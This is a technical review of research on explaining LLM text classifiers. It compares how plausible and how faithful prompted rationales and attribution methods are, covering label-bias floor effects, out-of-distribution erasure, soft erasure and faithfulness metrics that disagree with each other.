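*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares the plausibility and faithfulness of prompted rationales with those of raw attention, saliency and Input×Gradient. The tests used three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The data were 300 examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER, and about 100 short biographies from MedicalBios, where the model has to say whether a person is a psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist or physician. Annotators marked the words in the biographies that support the answer.

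Each method could highlight as many words as the annotators had marked in that text. For prompted rationales, the prompt included this number. Without it, the models' choices agreed less with the annotators in every case. The plausibility score is token F1 and the faithfulness score is flip rate, both as percentages. The table gives the MedicalBios results for the two Llama models as their developers released them.

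| Source of the highlighted words | F1, Llama-2 | Flip rate, Llama-2 | F1, Llama-3 | Flip rate, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted rationale | 49.77 | 20.56 | 59.99 | 36.94 |
| Input×Gradient | 37.84 | 37.38 | 45.61 | 28.83 |
| Saliency | 36.49 | 37.38 | 39.68 | 27.03 |
| Attention | 31.79 | 25.23 | 26.48 | 21.62 |
| Random words | 21.97 | 15.89 | 21.97 | 4.50 |

For Llama-2, the prompted rationale is by far the most plausible of the four methods by F1 and the least faithful by flip rate. The percentages match a test set of 107 biographies, in which masking the prompted words changed 22 answers, masking the words from Input×Gradient changed 40, and masking random words changed 17. The difference of five between prompted and random words is well within sampling error, so Llama-2's prompted rationales may be no more faithful than randomly chosen words.

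The result for Llama-3 on the same biographies is quite different, so an evaluator who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The methods rank in the same order on both tests: the prompted rationale, Input×Gradient, saliency and attention. The prompted rationale leads Input×Gradient on the flip rate by only nine texts out of 111, which could be chance, but it is far ahead of random words.

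The inversion for Llama-2 comes entirely from the prompted rationale. Among the three attribution methods, Input×Gradient has the highest F1, followed closely by saliency and then attention. Input×Gradient and saliency tie on flip rate, and attention is again last. The pattern is the same for Mistral. The next table gives the rank correlation between F1 and flip rate, computed from the published scores. The first figure in each cell covers all four methods, and the one in parentheses excludes the prompted rationale.

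| Data | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalBios, before fine-tuning | −0.20 (1.00) | −0.32 (0.87) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| MedicalBios, after fine-tuning | 0.60 (0.50) | 0.00 (0.87) | 0.80 (1.00) |
| e-SNLI, after fine-tuning | 0.80 (0.50) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.80 (1.00) |
| FEVER, after fine-tuning | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.95 (1.00) |

Every coefficient for the attribution methods alone is at least 0.5, but this is limited evidence of agreement, because three methods ranked at random reach a coefficient of 1 one time in six, and saliency and Input×Gradient often score almost the same. The figures mostly show that raw attention is the least plausible of the three methods and usually the least faithful.

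Prompted rationales behave differently partly because of the question Fayyaz and colleagues asked. For the biographies, the prompt gives the profession and asks for the words that indicate why the person is described that way. An annotator could answer this question without knowing anything about the model. The attribution methods instead explain the prompt in which the model does the classification. A prompted rationale obtained this way shows which words the model can recognise as evidence, but the model's classification may not depend on them.

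Fayyaz and colleagues report that the models sometimes return the wrong number of words or words that do not occur in the text, which may also lower the scores of prompted rationales. In one e-SNLI example, annotators marked "Five" and "ten", but Mistral returned "Five children" and "ten children". If a model returns too few words, or words that the program can't find, fewer words get masked and the flip rate drops. This may explain why, for Llama-3 on e-SNLI before fine-tuning, masking the prompted words changed 15.33% of answers while masking random words changed 18.00%, even though the prompted words had a higher F1 (43.07 against 26.54).

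The two scores can also come from explanations of different labels. Fayyaz and colleagues use the correct label for F1, because the annotators were explaining that label, and the predicted label for the flip rate. This matters little on MedicalBios, where the models are right 83% to 90% of the time. On e-SNLI, the models were right only 31% to 38% of the time before fine-tuning, so for most examples the F1 and the flip rate come from two different explanations.

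### What fine-tuning changed

Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples of each task, for ten passes through the data. Although these examples included no human rationales, Input×Gradient agreed more closely with the annotators on e-SNLI after fine-tuning, with F1 rising from 35.43 to 46.38 for Llama-2. Over the ten passes on FEVER, its F1 correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.70 to 0.97, depending on the model. This fits the argument that, to become accurate, a model has to use the evidence that annotators marked.

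Prompted rationales did not improve in the same way. The F1 of Llama-3's rationales on e-SNLI fell from 43.07 to 30.03 while its classification accuracy rose, and F1 and accuracy had a correlation of −0.90. In this case, learning to classify better apparently made the model worse at identifying the evidence.

After fine-tuning, Input×Gradient had a higher flip rate than the prompted rationale for every model and dataset. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are more faithful than prompting, but this does not hold for every method. For Llama-3 on MedicalBios, the prompted rationale had a flip rate of 16.07, compared with 15.18 for saliency and 10.71 for attention.

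The prompted rationale remained the most plausible source for both Llama models on MedicalBios. On FEVER, it had the lowest F1 of the four sources for all three models and also scored below random words. The high coefficients in the FEVER row therefore come partly from prompting doing poorly on both tests.

### The floor effect from label bias

The second table leaves out the e-SNLI and FEVER results from before fine-tuning because most of those flip rates are not useful for ranking the methods. For Mistral on e-SNLI, masking the words chosen by attention, saliency or Input×Gradient changed none of the 300 answers, while masking the prompted rationale changed three (1%). Ranking the methods by these rates would make prompting the most faithful, based on only three sentence pairs.

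The cause is label bias, the tendency of a model to give one label to almost every input. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" for over 80% of the e-SNLI pairs. Suppose a model answers "entailment" for 99 pairs in 100, and also when every word is masked. Masking the entire text can then change only one answer in 100. A perfect explanation and a useless one would both have flip rates near zero. This floor effect would make every method look unfaithful and hide the differences between methods.

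Let $c$ be the label that the model gives to a fully masked text. The flip rate from masking everything is then the share of texts whose original label was not $c$:

$$\text{flip rate}_{\text{all}} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i)=c]$$

Fayyaz and colleagues report how many of each model's answers change when the whole text is blanked out, which shows how much room the test has to separate methods. On e-SNLI before fine-tuning, the figure is 0% for Mistral and Llama-2 but 79% for Llama-3, although Llama-3 was also biased towards "entailment". The difference is probably because Llama-3 gives a different label to a blank text. Label bias therefore holds scores near zero only when the model's favoured label is also its answer to a blank text. Even on Llama-3, the three attribution methods scored only slightly above random, changing 21% to 23% of answers compared with 18% for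 randomly chosen words.

Masking some words can change more answers than masking everything, so the figure for masking everything is not a strict upper limit. On FEVER before fine-tuning, masking random words changed 12.67% of Llama-3's answers, while masking everything changed only 1.33%. Masking the prompted words or the human-marked words also changed 1.33%. Masking everything, the prompted words or the human-marked words also gave identical figures for Mistral (1.70%) and Llama-2 (0%).

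Label bias alone does not explain why random words did better than all of these. Random words may have done better because the human and prompted words, and the "everything" condition, cover only the evidence passage, while the other methods could also pick words from the claim. A model that judged claims from what it had learned in training would ignore the evidence but react to a damaged claim. Fayyaz and colleagues do not test this explanation.

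Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that floor effects explain why earlier studies found faithfulness to depend so much on the model and the task. One of those studies, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, left out the examples the model got wrong, which on tasks like these could be more than half the data. Fayyaz and colleagues keep every example and use fine-tuning to reduce the bias. On e-SNLI, this raised the flip rate for Mistral's saliency words from 0% to 50%.

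Fine-tuning makes the test usable, but it also changes the model, so users of Llama-2 as released learn little about its explanations from the results. Comprehensiveness would be an alternative for the original model, since it does not require the label to change.

Flip rates can also fall after fine-tuning. On MedicalBios, where the models already did well, the rate for Llama-2's Input×Gradient words dropped from 37.38 to 16.81, and the rates for the other methods dropped too. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use more cues, so the words left unmasked were enough to keep the answer. If so, the drop reflects how the model spreads its reliance over the text more than it reflects the attribution method.

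### Prompted rationales and relevance propagation

In the biographies, where the models did well without fine-tuning, prompted rationales agreed with people better than the attribution methods did. A second study, *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), found a much larger gap in the same direction on film reviews. It compared prompted rationales with layer-wise relevance propagation on Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The data were short sentences from film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and English news articles that annotators had checked for signs of forced labour.

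They asked for a rationale only when the model had classified the text correctly, which avoids the mismatch between correct and predicted labels. They also had to limit the length of the rationales, because without a limit the models returned about 80% of the tokens in a film review, where people had marked about 30%.

Brandl and Eberle measure agreement with Cohen's kappa because F1 rises when people mark more of the text, even for random highlights. When a method and the annotators mark the same number of words, and $s$ is the share of words marked, the two scores are related by

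$$\kappa = \frac{F_1 - s}{1-s}$$

A random highlight has an expected F1 of $s$, so its expected kappa is zero. The formula allows a rough comparison of the two studies. On the biographies in Fayyaz and colleagues' data, the prompted rationales correspond to a kappa of about 0.36 for Llama-2 and 0.49 for Llama-3. Input×Gradient corresponds to about 0.20 and 0.30, respectively.

On the English film reviews, the prompted rationales from Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 with the human rationales. Mixtral's kappa was only 0.32 to 0.35, but it marked about 14% of the tokens, while people marked 29%. Because of that difference, its kappa could not have been much above 0.57 even if people had marked every word it did. Measured by F1, the other three models' rationales agreed with people more closely than annotators from different demographic groups had agreed with each other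 in the original annotation study. Brandl and Eberle note that most models were probably trained on the English reviews, which may help them.

Brandl and Eberle found slight or no agreement between relevance propagation and human annotators, even though the method was set to select exactly as many words as the annotators had marked. In Danish and Italian, kappa was around zero for relevance propagation, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama-3's prompted rationales.

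The news articles were harder. For "abuse of vulnerability", one of the signs of forced labour, the prompted rationales had a kappa of only 0.06 to 0.16, and the models classified between 39% and 65% of the articles correctly. For physical and sexual violence, where accuracy was 90%, kappa was 0.24 to 0.44. It may be easier for anyone to agree on which words show violence than on which show vulnerability. The pattern also matches the results from Fayyaz and colleagues, in which prompted rationales were most plausible on the dataset where the models performed best.

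To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted words and measured the probability of the correct answer. They found that masking human, prompted and relevance-propagation highlights lowered this probability by similar amounts, though the ranking depended on the model and the task. If masking is a fair test, two explanations of the same prediction can be about equally faithful even when one matches human highlights well and the other hardly matches them at all.

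Relevance propagation's weak agreement may come from the instructions in the prompt. Brandl and Eberle found that the tokens with the most relevance were usually in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a label. The remaining relevance is spread over the words of the film review, so their order may be mostly noise. Ordinary classifiers do not have this problem because their input contains no instructions. The problem also limits what the comparable erasure scores prove, since Brandl and Eberle describe masking the relevance-propagation words as having a limited effect.

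The erasure scores also compare highlights of different lengths. Relevance propagation kept as many words as the annotators had marked, but the prompts for the news articles set no limit. For "abuse of vulnerability", Llama-3 named 23% of the tokens, and people had marked 5%. Masking more words usually lowers the probability further, so the test favoured Llama-3's prompted rationales there. On the English film reviews, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mixtral named fewer tokens than people had marked, so the test put their prompted rationales at a disadvantage.

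### Masking the words that people marked

Fayyaz and colleagues also masked the human rationales, and this often changed the answer more than masking the words any method chose. The table shows flip rates after fine-tuning, in percent. "Best method" is the highest rate among the prompted rationale and the three attribution methods.

| Data and model | Random words | Best method | Human rationale | All words |
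|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 27.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 68.67 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-2 | 26.67 | 46.67 | 50.00 | 57.33 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3 | 28.33 | 46.00 | 51.00 | 81.33 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 5.00 | 12.33 | 18.67 | 23.00 |
| FEVER, Llama-2 | 7.00 | 12.33 | 14.33 | 19.33 |
| FEVER, Llama-3 | 8.67 | 14.00 | 18.00 | 29.67 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral | 2.65 | 16.81 | 14.16 | 84.96 |
| MedicalBios, Llama-2 | 5.31 | 16.81 | 20.35 | 72.57 |
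| MedicalBios, Llama-3 | 0.89 | 18.75 | 22.32 | 73.21 |

They write that the methods "consistently underperform human rationales", which is a little too strong. The human rationale does better in seven of the nine rows, ties in one and does worse in one, Mistral on MedicalBios, where the saliency and Input×Gradient words both do better. Before fine-tuning, the human rationale does better on MedicalBios for all three models but much worse on FEVER, because of the odd results there. On e-SNLI, the flip rates for Mistral and Llama-2 before fine-tuning are too close to zero to compare.

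Human rationales have the highest possible plausibility because plausibility is measured by agreement with them. Their strong results on erasure support the argument that plausibility and faithfulness scores agree. The annotators knew nothing about these models, but the words they marked affected the models' answers. The GPT-4 rankings in Lu and Ma's study gave a similar result for BERT.

The same numbers reflect poorly on the attribution methods. An ideal method with full access to the model should find a set of words at least as influential as the set chosen by an annotator who has never seen the model. Attribution methods may fall short partly because they score words one at a time, so a ranking can be right about each word and still produce a poor set. For example, if a biography mentions a surgical qualification and later a surgical post, the highest scores may all go to the first phrase,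 and masking it leaves the second in place. Annotators who mark all the evidence would cover both.

High flip rates for human rationales do not mean that the models reason as people do. On the biographies, masking the human rationales changed 14% to 22% of the answers, while masking all the words changed 73% to 85%. For most biographies, the model could still reach the same answer from words that the annotators left unmarked. Some answers also change because masked text is unnatural, and the random-words column gives some idea of how many.

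A rationale that partly matches the human one can be much less faithful. Before fine-tuning, about half of the words Llama-2 picked when prompted for a rationale on the biographies were words that people had marked. Masking the human rationale changed 50.47% of its answers, while masking the prompted one changed 20.56%. The F1 score gives credit for each shared word, but changing an answer may require removing all the evidence together. A method can therefore score well on plausibility even when masking the words it picks leaves enough evidence for the model to keep its answer.

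### Newer models

There is little evidence on newer models. The newest models that Fayyaz and colleagues and Brandl and Eberle tested date from 2024. Fayyaz and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more than any other model they tested on all three datasets (F1 of 52.53, 43.23 and 60.77). However, they give flip rates only for the three open models, so their results do not show whether GPT-4 Turbo's convincing rationales are faithful.

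Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, measured both plausibility and faithfulness for ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their explanations are rewritten texts instead of highlights. The model classifies a film review or an e-SNLI pair, rewrites the text with as few changes as possible so that its own answer would change, and then classifies the new version. The faithfulness score is the share of texts for which the answer changes. The plausibility score is the share of the edits that fall inside the human rationale.

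Plausibility and faithfulness scores both rise with model size. With the plainest of the three prompts, the rank correlation between the two scores across the ten models, computed from the published results, is 0.83 on the film reviews and 0.76 on e-SNLI. Size alone could produce these correlations, because a larger model may be better both at following the instruction to rewrite and at spotting the evidence.

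Comparing prompts for the same model removes the effect of model size. One prompt had the model name the words behind its answer and then edit only those words. It produced the highest overlap with human rationales in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Another prompt, which kept the original classification in the conversation, gave the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for the words first makes the explanation look more human but makes it less faithful.

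Their published scores support only part of this. Asking for the words first gave a lower flip rate than keeping the conversation in 13 of 20 cases, but lower than the plain prompt in only nine. The clearest inversion is in the three Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more. On both datasets, asking for the words first raised their overlap with human rationales and lowered their flip rate compared with the plain prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both scores rose.

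Unlike masking, this test lets the model flip its answer by adding a strong new phrase, so a flip shows that the model can predict what would change its answer but not that it knows what produced it. Another check is to ask for two kinds of explanation of the same decision, as *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) does for the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The parts of the records that the model scored as important overlapped little with the parts it changed to reverse the decision for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, and overlapped more for Claude-4.6.

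*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether self-explanations are faithful. It also argues that erasure tests, which remove the explanation's words and compare the outputs, rest on assumptions that do not hold for language models, and it includes the test that Fayyaz and colleagues used. The floor effect is one example of these assumptions failing, but an evaluator can detect it by masking the whole text and counting how many answers change.

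## How to find out why the two scores differ

When the plausibility and faithfulness scores of the same heat-maps disagree, the cause may lie in the model, the human rationales or the erasure test. Each cause affects the data differently, so an evaluator can check for them one at a time. Two simpler faults are worth ruling out first, since either can produce a gap by itself. Label bias can hold every flip rate near zero, and a program may average gradient vectors instead of taking their length.

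### The model uses a shortcut

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, the methods with the best erasure scores will get low plausibility scores. The sign of a shortcut is that the same odd word, such as a name or a punctuation mark, ranks near the top in many unrelated texts with the same predicted label. A list of the words that most often rank first, with their counts under each label, will usually show this.

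Odd words in such a list may be words the model relies on, or they may be there because the attribution method is poor. To find out which, researchers plant a feature in the training data, make sure the model has to use it, and check whether the method highlights it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) first randomize the labels, keeping each with probability $r$ and switching it otherwise. With two labels, a model that uses only the original evidence can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so at $r=0.5$ that evidence is useless. They then alter each input in a way that depends on its new label, and any model whose accuracy is well above $\max(r, 1-r)$ must be using the alteration. An earlier test put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their labels but did not randomize the labels first. Zhou and colleagues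 found that a network trained on those images did well on the animals alone and also on the backgrounds alone, so it was unclear which a correct heat-map should highlight.

For text, they gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer labelled over 97% of the test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention weight, so a reader of the heat-map would not have guessed that nothing else mattered. Models that first select some words and then classify from those alone picked articles almost exclusively, which shows that the articles were not hard to find.

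In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, and those in the first half were either all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Over 11 training runs, attention gave an average of 12.0% of its weight to the informative articles and about 12.6% to the uninformative ones.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes a test that keeps the ordinary evidence in place. The researchers enlarged each of three real datasets (SST-2, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not) by 20% with synthetic examples. Each synthetic example is a real text with made-up tokens inserted that determine its label. In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In the others, the label depends on whether two tokens are both present or on the order of two tokens.

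They then checked whether a model trained on the mixed data labels nearly all the synthetic test texts correctly, and whether one trained on the original data does no better than chance on them. BERT and an LSTM passed both checks, with at least 99.7% accuracy after training on the mixed data and 50% after training on the original data. The table gives the lowest and highest precision (the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted) over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

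| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Input×Gradient (dot product) | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |

If the L2 gradient produces strange heat-maps for a BERT classifier, the developer has some reason to trust them and look for a shortcut. Strange heat-maps from the dot-product version of Input×Gradient are weaker evidence, because that method often missed a token that decided the label. The BERT results do not hold for the LSTM, so the test with planted shortcuts has to use the same kind of model as the real comparison.

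A model can reach high accuracy without using everything the researchers planted. *AttributionLab (2023)* describes a network that reached 100% accuracy on images with planted objects at the centre and the edge, although it used only those at the edge. The two-token shortcuts above have a similar weakness, because every synthetic test text contains the second token and a model that ignored it would still pass both accuracy checks. The researchers made this less likely by also putting single tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. The single-token version does not have this problem.

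A newer approach examines the network's internals. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts (2025)* reports that shortcuts change the attention patterns of particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Its method finds these heads and scores each token based on their behavior.

When the scores differ because the model uses a shortcut, the difference is real. The faithful explanation is implausible because the model's reasons are implausible, and a developer who treated the difference as an error and corrected it would lose the most useful result of the comparison.

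### The human rationales are incomplete, redundant or disputed

A faithful method scores lower on plausibility when annotators miss evidence or mark more than the model needs. A sign of missed evidence is that most of the method's top-ranked words that annotators left unmarked look like reasonable evidence.

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran the erasure test on human rationales as if an attribution method had produced them. They used six datasets: e-SNLI, FEVER, the long movie reviews, SST, MultiRC (reading-comprehension questions) and WikiAttack (comments by Wikipedia editors, with personal attacks marked). A higher score is better in their definition of sufficiency, so the figures below convert it to the fall in probability used elsewhere.

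In some of their examples, the annotators marked too few words. One FEVER claim is that the album "No Way Out" came out in 1997, and the rationale includes the release date but not the album's title. When the model was given only the marked words, its probability for its answer fell by 0.995. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, the annotators marked one, and deleting it lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other insult remained.

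In other examples, a sound rationale gets a poor score. For a picture of a man who "sits" on a couch and a hypothesis that he is "laying down", people marked those words, which fairly explain the contradiction. But with only those words as input, the probability fell by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had not learned the contrast between sitting and lying.

The human rationales' erasure scores varied widely with the model. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models, and removing the marked words lowered its probabilities by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. For logistic regression and random forests, the drops were tiny. Keeping only the marked words also lowered RoBERTa's probabilities more than those of the two simpler models on five of the six datasets. The scores kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, so two checkpoints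 of one model can have different scores.

They varied by label as well. A comment without a personal attack has nothing to mark, so its rationale is usually empty. The model also answers "no attack" when the text is blank, which makes the empty rationale look nearly perfect on sufficiency and useless on comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues therefore compare every score with the effect of removing the whole text. Let $N = f(x) - f(\varnothing)$ be the probability the model loses when it gets a blank input. In the notation used here, their two normalized scores simplify to

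$$\text{normalized comprehensiveness}=\frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{N},\qquad \text{normalized sufficiency}=1-\frac{\text{sufficiency}}{N}$$

Both corrected scores are clipped to between 0 and 1, and higher is better. After this correction, the "no attack" rationales were barely more informative than an empty highlight. On FEVER, a large difference in comprehensiveness between the two labels mostly disappeared, which suggests that the model's bias caused it. The correction needs one extra run of the model per text, far fewer than a search over word orders needs. It becomes unstable when $N$ is close to zero.

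Another of their checks separates what the rationale contains from what the model uses. They trained and tested a second model on the marked words alone. With human rationales, this gave higher accuracy than training and testing on whole texts for the movie reviews and e-SNLI, but not for SST and WikiAttack. If a rationale-only model does well while the original model scores badly on the erasure test, the marked words contain the evidence but the original model relies on something else.

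They also deleted random words from each rationale, in steps of 5%, and plotted both normalized scores as more words disappeared. The shapes of the curves suggest what kind of rationale it is:

| Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score | Likely property of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Falls fast | Falls fast | Brief, with little to spare |
| Falls slowly | Falls fast | Redundant words |
| Falls slowly | Falls slowly | Irrelevant words |
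| Falls fast | Falls slowly | Words that count only together |

By this scheme, the rationales for the movie reviews, SST and WikiAttack are redundant, while those for e-SNLI and MultiRC depend on combinations of words. On FEVER both curves fall fast. Carton and colleagues call this pattern irrelevance in their text, but it counts as brevity under their table, so the labels should be used with some care.

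Incomplete and redundant rationales make the two scores look less related than they are. The simplest check is to show annotators the top-ranked words they did not mark and ask whether each one supports the label. If they say that most of these words do, the plausibility score was too low. Where annotators disagree, as they often did on HateXplain, an evaluator can score each method against each annotator separately and see whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

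### Erasure produces texts unlike the training data

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that erasing words produces strange inputs of a kind the model did not learn from in training. Its output on them therefore depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and other settings that people do not expect to affect an explanation. They question the usual complaint about erasure, that an output may fall only because the text has become strange. For one trained model, they argue, there is nothing to disentangle, since the words changed and so did the prediction.

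They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in training, so every erasure score depends on the model's arbitrary output for that token. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but one run gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.8. The word's comprehensiveness is 0.45 in the first run and 0.15 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about it.

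The sign of this cause is a faithfulness score that changes a lot between training runs, or between deleting and masking, while accuracy barely changes. BERT on the movie reviews in the 2020 benchmark may be an example, because the erasure area of L2 saliency varied widely across five runs. An evaluator can check by running the model from each training run on a blank text and comparing the outputs.

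Hase and colleagues address this problem by also training the model on incomplete texts. For each training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models became much more robust to inputs with words removed. Some of the five ways of removing words produced less strange inputs than others, but changing the training helped far more than choosing among them.

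Retraining on the shortened copies makes the test fairer, but the result applies to the retrained model, which differs slightly from a classifier already in use. The copies may also teach the model something unwanted, because a review reduced to 5% of its words often contains no opinion, and the model still has to produce the label.

Some training methods for language models now use a similar idea. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that learns to fill in masked words instead of only predicting the next one. Its developers claim that it has learned a representation of "no information at this position", so masking words does not take it outside its training data. Even if this is true, it would not help with a model trained in the ordinary way.

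#### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, change the erasure and leave the model alone. Instead of removing whole words, they randomly set some entries of each word's embedding $x_i$ to zero, depending on its attribution score $a_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i,\qquad e_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

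Here $e_i$ is a list of random zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $q_i$ is the chance of keeping each entry. For sufficiency $q_i = a_i$, so important words stay mostly intact, and for comprehensiveness $q_i = 1-a_i$, so they lose the most. The EvalxNLP package uses this kind of erasure. Another advantage of this erasure is that it accounts for how much more important one word is than another, which an ordinary top-$k$ cut-off ignores.

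Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard scores by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a faithfulness score ranks a real method's heat-map above a random one. Averaged over five attribution methods and four datasets, diagnosticity was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for hard comprehensiveness, and 0.462 for soft sufficiency and 0.349 for hard sufficiency.

The soft scores are better, but three of the four figures are below 0.5, which is about what a coin toss would get. Ties may explain some of the shortfall. The scores count any rise in probability as zero, so a real and a random heat-map can both get zero, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The measure also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random ones, which was not true for BERT on the long reviews in the 2020 benchmark.

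Under soft erasure, methods may also score differently because they give high scores to different amounts of text, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information (2026)* points out. For example, a heat-map that gave every word a score of 1 would keep the whole text in the sufficiency test and blank out the whole text in the comprehensiveness test, so both normalized scores would be perfect. Adding the two scores, as *Noiser (2025)* does for its attributions of large language models, does not cancel this bias, because high scores help in both tests.

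The proposed correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the erasure reaches a fixed target. Suppose one method scores two words 0.8 and 0.2 and another scores them 0.4 and 0.1. Both rank the words identically, but the first blanks out half of the text on average and the second a quarter. With a target of one half, the first needs no change. For the second, $\alpha \approx 0.46$ turns the scores into about 0.65 and 0.35, so it also blanks out half.

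Random noise in the faithfulness score lowers its correlation with any other measure, so it usually makes plausibility and faithfulness look less related than they are. Differences in how much text the methods mark can raise or lower the correlation, depending on which methods give high scores to more of the text.

### The faithfulness scores contradict each other

Even without strange inputs, different measures of faithfulness can rank the same heat-maps in different orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a small model to prove it. It has four inputs, which can stand for four words. With all four present, the model gives its prediction a probability of 1 (after dividing their numbers by 20). Removing one word lowers this by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, for words 1 to 4 respectively. With only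 two words left, the probability is:

| Words kept | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Three heat-maps, here called P, Q and R, are compared on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity is the average squared difference between a word's attribution and the fall in probability when that word is removed, so lower is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two words with the highest attributions in each heat-map.

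| Heat-map | Scores of words 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each measure gives a different heat-map the best score. P shows exactly how the probability changes when one word is removed. Q highlights the two words that preserve most of the probability when only they are kept. R highlights words 3 and 4. Removing either one has little effect because the other largely makes up for it, but removing both lowers the probability from 1 to 0.05.

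Zhou and colleagues note that redundant words cause a similar problem, because an erasure test that removes them one after another treats the first one removed as useless.

Now suppose annotators had marked words 1 and 2. The token F1 scores of P, Q and R would be 1, 0.5 and 0. The rank correlation between plausibility and faithfulness would then be 1 if faithfulness were measured by infidelity, −0.5 if by sufficiency and −1 if by comprehensiveness. The same heat-maps of the same model could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether plausible explanations are faithful, depending on which metric a study reported.

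Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because a heat-map can be interpreted in different ways, not because of errors in measuring one quantity. It can be taken to predict how the output changes when a word changes, to identify the words the prediction depends on, or to identify words that are enough to support it. They sort eight published measures into these groups and conclude that the choice among them must depend on what the explanation is for.

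Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, listing the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise a risk score by 4 points, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. The Shapley values divide the score correctly, but the notice omits the changes that would help the applicant most, since fixing either the history or the credit use would lower the score by the full 4 points.

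Their account does not cover all of the disagreement between published scores. Some of it may come from the erased texts. In Zhao and Aletras's results, for example, DeepLIFT has the highest diagnosticity of the five methods under soft comprehensiveness (0.561) but the second lowest under the hard version (0.372). Across the five methods, the rank correlation between the hard and soft versions is −0.8 for comprehensiveness and 0.9 for sufficiency. With only five methods these correlations are rough, and four of the soft comprehensiveness scores lie between 0.514 and 0.526. Still, two versions of one measure should agree better than the two versions of comprehensiveness do.

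If the correlation with plausibility changes size or direction when the evaluator switches faithfulness measures, the choice of measure may explain why the two scores differ. To check, the evaluator can compute at least one measure from each of the three groups and report them all. An evaluator who chooses a measure after seeing the results could pick the one that gives the level of agreement they hoped for.

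### The method and the test replace words in the same way

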